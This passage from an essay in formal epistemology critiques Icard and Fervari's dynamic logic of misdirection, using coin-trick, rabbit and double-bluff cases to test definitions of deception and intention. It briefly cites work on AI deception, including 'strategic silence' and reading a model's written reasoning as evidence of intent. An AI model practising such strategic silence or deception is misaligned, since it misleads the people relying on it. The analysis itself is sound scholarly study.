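Icard and Fervari point out that the conditions for show- do not involve any "doxastic notion of belief". This makes the absent-minded performer, a, a deceiver. She means to pass the coin to her right hand for her partner b to see, but it sticks to her left palm. Her eyes are on the palm, but she is thinking about her next trick and assumes that the coin has crossed, as it also appears to b. Since the coin is in the left hand and a observes it there, the conditions for a bogus showing hold. Under Dis, she is also hiding the coin. Under the other three definitions, she deceives nobody, because she makes the same mistake as b.

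DLM's update then has a strange effect on her own beliefs. For a basic proposition ℓ:

```
    [show-(ℓ),e] B_a ¬ℓ
↔   pre(e) → B_a [show-(ℓ),e] ¬ℓ     (a takes e to be happening)
↔   pre(e) → B_a ⊤                   (ℓ is false whenever e has happened)
↔   ⊤
```

After a bogus showing, the performer believes that what she showed is false, whatever she believed before. If she did not know where the coin was, she learns it by performing the trick. If she was sure that it had crossed, no world accessible to her meets the precondition of e, and she ends in the empty belief state. The action model assumes that the performer knows what she is doing, but the precondition does not require it. To represent the accident properly, the model should have a's arrow from e lead to f, as b's does. Both would then believe that the coin had crossed.

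The observation condition also excludes some real deceivers. A magician may look at her right hand to draw the audience's eyes there, while knowing by touch that the coin is in her left. She does not see the coin, so in DLM she cannot perform the fake pass, and neither can a blind magician. Reading the observation atoms more broadly would help, but Icard and Fervari restrict them to sight and explicitly set aside kinesthetic perception.

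Some deceivers neither see nor believe that the thing they show is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real rabbit also lives. Evelyn sees the fake one and telephones to say she is looking at a rabbit. Alyce has no way of knowing which rabbit Evelyn can see, but she seems to have deceived her. Like the case of Michael and the bridge, this case supports Carson's weaker condition on what a deceiver believes.

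**Mistakes.** DLM handles an honest mistake well if the performer puts it into words. She believes that the coin is in her right hand and says so, which is a tell+. But she cannot sincerely *show* something false. If the coin looks to her as if it is in her right hand when it is in her left, she can't perform show+ because the coin isn't there, and she can't perform show- because she doesn't observe that it isn't. (The printed precondition of show-, which contradicts Icard and Fervari's own description, happens to fit this case exactly.)

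The true lie also has no visual counterpart. If a believes she is faking the pass but the coin crosses, what she shows is true, so it is not a show-.

In the causal-game definition, whether an honest mistake counts as deception depends on what the speaker would have done otherwise. The partner in the bet would have said "left" if she had known that the coin was there, so she counts as believing what she says. A seller might think that a car is sound but be willing to say so even if she thought otherwise, to make the sale. Her words do not depend on the car's condition, so on the behavioural test she has no belief about it. If the car is faulty, the definition counts her as deceiving the buyer, even though she believed what she said in the ordinary sense.

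### Misleading truths and silences

Suppose agent a has slipped the coin from her right hand back into her left, and truthfully says "I put it in my right hand a moment ago". Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also relies on its tense, as it was meant to suggest that there had never been one.

All three belief-based definitions count this as deception. In DLM it is a tell+, which is the truthful type of telling. The logic still predicts the result correctly, since if b thinks a coin put in the right hand a moment ago is still there, she will believe it is there now. Icard and Fervari initially distinguish genuine from misleading acts by whether the performer wants to inform people or mislead them, but for telling, their plus and minus signs mark whether the speaker believes what she says.

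A *double bluff* is harder to handle. In a joke said to be Freud's favourite, Pavel tells Trofim on a train that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, reasoning that Pavel wants him to think the destination is Minsk and so is really going to Pinsk. If Trofim were slightly less clever and concluded that Pavel was going to Minsk, Pavel's true statement would have deceived him, provided that Pavel intended this. No tell+ can have that result, because Trofim must end up believing that Pavel is going to Pinsk, or else believing everything.

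**Silence.** Suppose b misread a casual movement of a's hands and thinks the coin is in the right hand. The performer, a, notices and says nothing. She has performed neither DLM action. Dis applies if it looked to b as if the coin had crossed, but not if b got the idea from a friend. Philosophers disagree about whether her silence is deception, as they do about omissions in general.

Under the causal-game definition, whether a deceived b depends on what a would have done if b had been bound to point to the right hand. If a would have kept quiet anyway, influencing b was not her reason for silence, so she did not deceive b. If a would have corrected b, perhaps because she likes to be helpful when it costs her nothing, then her silence was deceptive. This distinction between saying nothing and deliberately keeping quiet seems sensible. The functional definition does not make it. That definition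 covers what *AI Deception* calls "strategic silence", and here a gains a euro from b's mistake.

Silence can also be a message. In the muddy children puzzle, children who know they are muddy are supposed to step forward. Van Ditmarsch observes that if everyone knows this rule, a child who knows she is muddy and stays put is lying. Similarly, if b says "It's in your right hand, tell me if I'm wrong", a's silence means "yes", and DLM could model it as a tell-.

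### Does a diamond make an act intentional?

Icard and Fervari define misdirection as intentional, but DLM has no operator for intention, so they use the diamond as a substitute. In their formula for the French Drop, diamonds ensure that each action's precondition holds, which they say means that the magician performs the actions intentionally. A box formula would also be true if the precondition failed. In that case, they say, either the magician is not misdirecting the spectators or she is doing so unintentionally.

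It is a mistake to read the box operator as covering unintentional misdirection when an action's precondition fails, because the action then cannot take place. The two operators differ in whether they require the action to be possible.

Accidental misdirection happens when the precondition holds, as it does for the absent-minded performer. The formula ⟨show-(r)⟩ B_b r is true of her before she moves, because the coin is not in her right hand and she observes this. It is also true of a performer who sees the coin in her left hand and is not thinking of doing a trick.

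The diamond implies a little more for tell-, because the precondition of tell- requires the speaker to believe that her words are false, so she knows she is being untruthful. But Carson's frightened witness also knows he is being untruthful, and he doesn't intend anyone to believe him.

The reduction axioms turn every formula of DLM into one about facts, observations and beliefs. So if two performers are alike in all of these and differ only in what they want, every formula true of one is true of the other. In their conclusion, Icard and Fervari say they assumed misdirection to be intentional without investigating the intention, and they mention causal logic, the logic of "seeing to it that" and causal games as ways to investigate it.

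### Three ways to represent intention

Three of the other accounts offer a test that DLM lacks: Sakama and colleagues' intention operator, Ward and colleagues' counterfactual, and "seeing to it that" from Bonnet and colleagues. The following performers all fake the pass in front of b, who believes that the coin has crossed:

| Performer | Intends b to believe r | Would have acted differently if b had been bound to point right | Knowingly sees to it that b believes r |
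|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win the bet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is practising, and knows that b is watching but doesn't care what she thinks | No | No | Yes |
| Wants to fool b, but has a contract to do the trick anyway | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wants to win the bet, but her pass works only half the time | Yes | Yes | No |

The diamond is true of all four, as long as they see the coin in their left hands.

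"Seeing to it" captures responsibility for a result, including foreseen side effects that the performer doesn't care about. It excludes the unreliable performer because she cannot guarantee the result, although she surely deceives b when her pass works. (DLM cannot represent her either. Icard and Fervari leave "a clumsy magician" for future work.)

The counterfactual test classifies both the practising and the unreliable performer correctly. It also lets a modeller work out what a performer intends from her payoffs. But it gives the wrong answer when she has two reasons for the same act, each sufficient by itself. The contracted magician would have done the trick even if b had been certain to lose, so by this test she did not intend to influence b.

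The operator gives the answer we want in every row, but only because the modeller decides in advance what each performer intends. The modeller needs evidence for that decision. For AI systems, some researchers use a model's written reasoning as evidence of its intentions, but *AI Deception* notes that it is uncertain whether this reasoning amounts to genuine intention.

The operator also does not connect the intention with the act. The older operator E_a ("*a* brings it about that") concerns the act and, as Heidenreich (2016) explains in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, treats agent *a* as the decisive factor. In his example, an estate agent dresses like an expert to impress a customer. If the customer believes that the estate agent is an expert only because a friend said so, the friend brought about the belief and the estate agent did not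 deceive the customer. The estate agent's intention is the same whether or not his clothes affect the customer's belief.

### An amended bogus showing

Heidenreich uses the philosophers' conditions as a checklist for judging formal definitions. By this checklist, a definition of deception should require an addressee, success, evidence, and the right belief and intention in the deceiver, but it should not require a statement.

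DLM's show- does well on most of this list. It involves no statement, it presents b with a false appearance, and it always succeeds. It lacks only the conditions on the deceiver's belief and intention, and both can go into its precondition:

```
pre(e)  :=  ¬ℓ ∧ B_a ¬ℓ ∧ I_a B_b ℓ
pre(f)  :=  ⊤
```

The effects of both events do not change. As before, setting the precondition of f to ⊤ repairs the model for an audience that has already seen the coin in the left hand.

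The new e no longer requires a to observe anything, so the magician who works by touch can perform it. The absent-minded performer and someone who is only practising can't. Agents in Sakama and colleagues' logic are aware of their intentions. If a is also aware of hers, the precondition holds at every world accessible to her, and her own beliefs stay consistent after the trick. To include Alyce and her rabbit, we can replace B_a ¬ℓ with the weaker ¬B_a ℓ.

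The intention has to be about b's belief itself. The formula I_a [show-(ℓ)] B_b ℓ means that a intends the showing to convince b, but [show-(ℓ)] B_b ℓ is true everywhere in DLM. If intention obeys the usual rules for modal operators, everyone intends whatever is true everywhere, so the formula holds even if a has never thought of doing a trick. With a diamond in place of the box, and the original precondition, the formula reduces to I_a (¬ℓ ∧ o_a ¬ℓ), which means that a intends the coin to be elsewhere and intends to see that it is.

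It also matters which belief a intends. Heidenreich criticises Barry O'Neill's account of lying because the liar in it intends the hearer to think that the liar believes p, rather than intending the hearer to believe p. A magician demonstrating the French Drop to colleagues intends neither belief. She wants the coin to look to them as if it has crossed, which is I_a o_b ℓ. Combined with an action that changes only what people observe, this formula would describe intentional misdirection of sight without deception. DLM's observation atoms would then express something that a belief operator can't.

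The amendment requires a to have the intention when e happens, but the intention need not be the reason e happens. Suppose a intends to fool b, but her left hand cramps around the coin just as she begins. If she notices, she meets the precondition, even though the coin stayed where it was by accident. Excluding this case would require something like Ward and colleagues' counterfactual. The language would also need a reduction axiom for intention to describe what a intends after the trick.

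### The case for leaving intention out

Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves intention out of his logic of lying and considers this reasonable. He compares the omission to one in AGM, the standard theory of belief revision, which describes how someone fits new information into her beliefs but not how she came to accept it.

The reduction axiom for belief supports him, since b's new beliefs depend on what she thinks is happening. If b mistakes a fake pass for a real one, she ends up with the same beliefs whether a is trying to win a bet, practising or not paying attention. A logic without intention can therefore isolate how the deception works. Adding I_a B_b ℓ to the precondition changes which performers count as deceivers, but not how b comes to be wrong.

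This defence applies to addressees who take things at face value, but Trofim works out where Pavel is going from what he thinks Pavel wants him to believe. To predict his conclusion, a model has to represent his beliefs about Pavel's intentions, even if it leaves out Pavel's actual intentions. The same is true of anyone who watches a French Drop knowing that the performer is a magician.
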